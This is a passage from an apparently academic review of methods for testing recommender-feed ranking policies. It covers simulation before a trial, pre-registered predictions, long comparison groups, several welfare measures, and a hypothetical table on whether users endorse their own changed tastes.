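However, requiring consent affects who takes part. In the six-month trial, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. Dropout was similar across the groups, so the comparison is still fair, but people who tolerate such an extension for months may not be typical. The extension also couldn't change feeds in phone apps, and the trial couldn't show how creators would respond if a platform adopted the new ranking for everyone.

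### A trial that uses both

Researchers could first simulate a new policy with several kinds of user, including extreme ones, and keep any version that looks dangerous out of the trial. They would then publish the simulators' predictions before the trial starts. For example, the three psychological rules from Curmei and colleagues differ on whether a person's taste settles, oscillates or returns to its baseline when a feed shows the same kind of item for months. A short weekly question in the feed could distinguish these patterns, and Stray and colleagues have already asked weekly questions this way.

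The predictions need dates so that an experiment can test them. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) combines a field experiment on a platform for short-term jobs with a calibrated simulation. Within a month, the new policy had shifted recommendations towards active job templates, as intended, but had not detectably increased the share of active job offers that found a worker. In the simulation, this benefit builds up slowly and is still growing after 200 rounds. Nobody knows how many days a round represents, so the lack of a detectable benefit after a month doesn't count against the simulation, and neither would the lack of one after a year. If the researchers had predicted when the benefit would appear, the trial could have shown the simulation to be wrong.

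None of the experiments in this section registered a simulator's predictions about tastes or welfare before the trial, but several did part of this. Hsu and colleagues checked their simulated YouTube Music listeners against live results, and Stray, Piccardi, Gauthier and Liu all registered their measurement plans in advance.

The trial needs a long-lasting comparison group. Stray and colleagues kept theirs for six months, but even that may be too short, because the effect on activity in the Facebook experiment reversed between one month and two years. It would also help to return part of the treated group to the old feed halfway through. Gauthier and colleagues measured the effects of switching the algorithm on and off in different people, so they couldn't fully separate the algorithm's effect from differences between the groups. Switching it on and then off for the same people would largely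 solve this.

Researchers should measure several indicators of welfare and decide beforehand what to do if they conflict. The six-month trial did the first, and its ten outcomes revealed the decline in people's experiences. Stray and colleagues present the conflict as a trade-off but do not say how much extra unpleasantness a given reduction in hostility would justify.

Finally, researchers can ask people whether they endorse the way they have changed. It is best to ask everyone beforehand too, and to put the same question to the comparison group at the end, since its members show roughly what the others would have thought without the new feed. Imagine two trials in which a music service leads people to like opera. The figures are the percentages who approve of such a change:

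| Trial | Everyone, before | Comparison group, after | People with the new feed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 62 | 75 |
| B | 15 | 16 | 75 |

A survey of the people with the new feed would give the same result in both trials. The other two columns show that most people in trial A already wanted the change, whereas the approval in trial B mostly developed along with the change. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see more of particular tweets, and Allcott's prices measure what access to Facebook is worth to its users, but neither method shows whether a person welcomes a change in their own tastes. Trial B wouldn't prove manipulation, since people often come to value things they had no wish to learn about.
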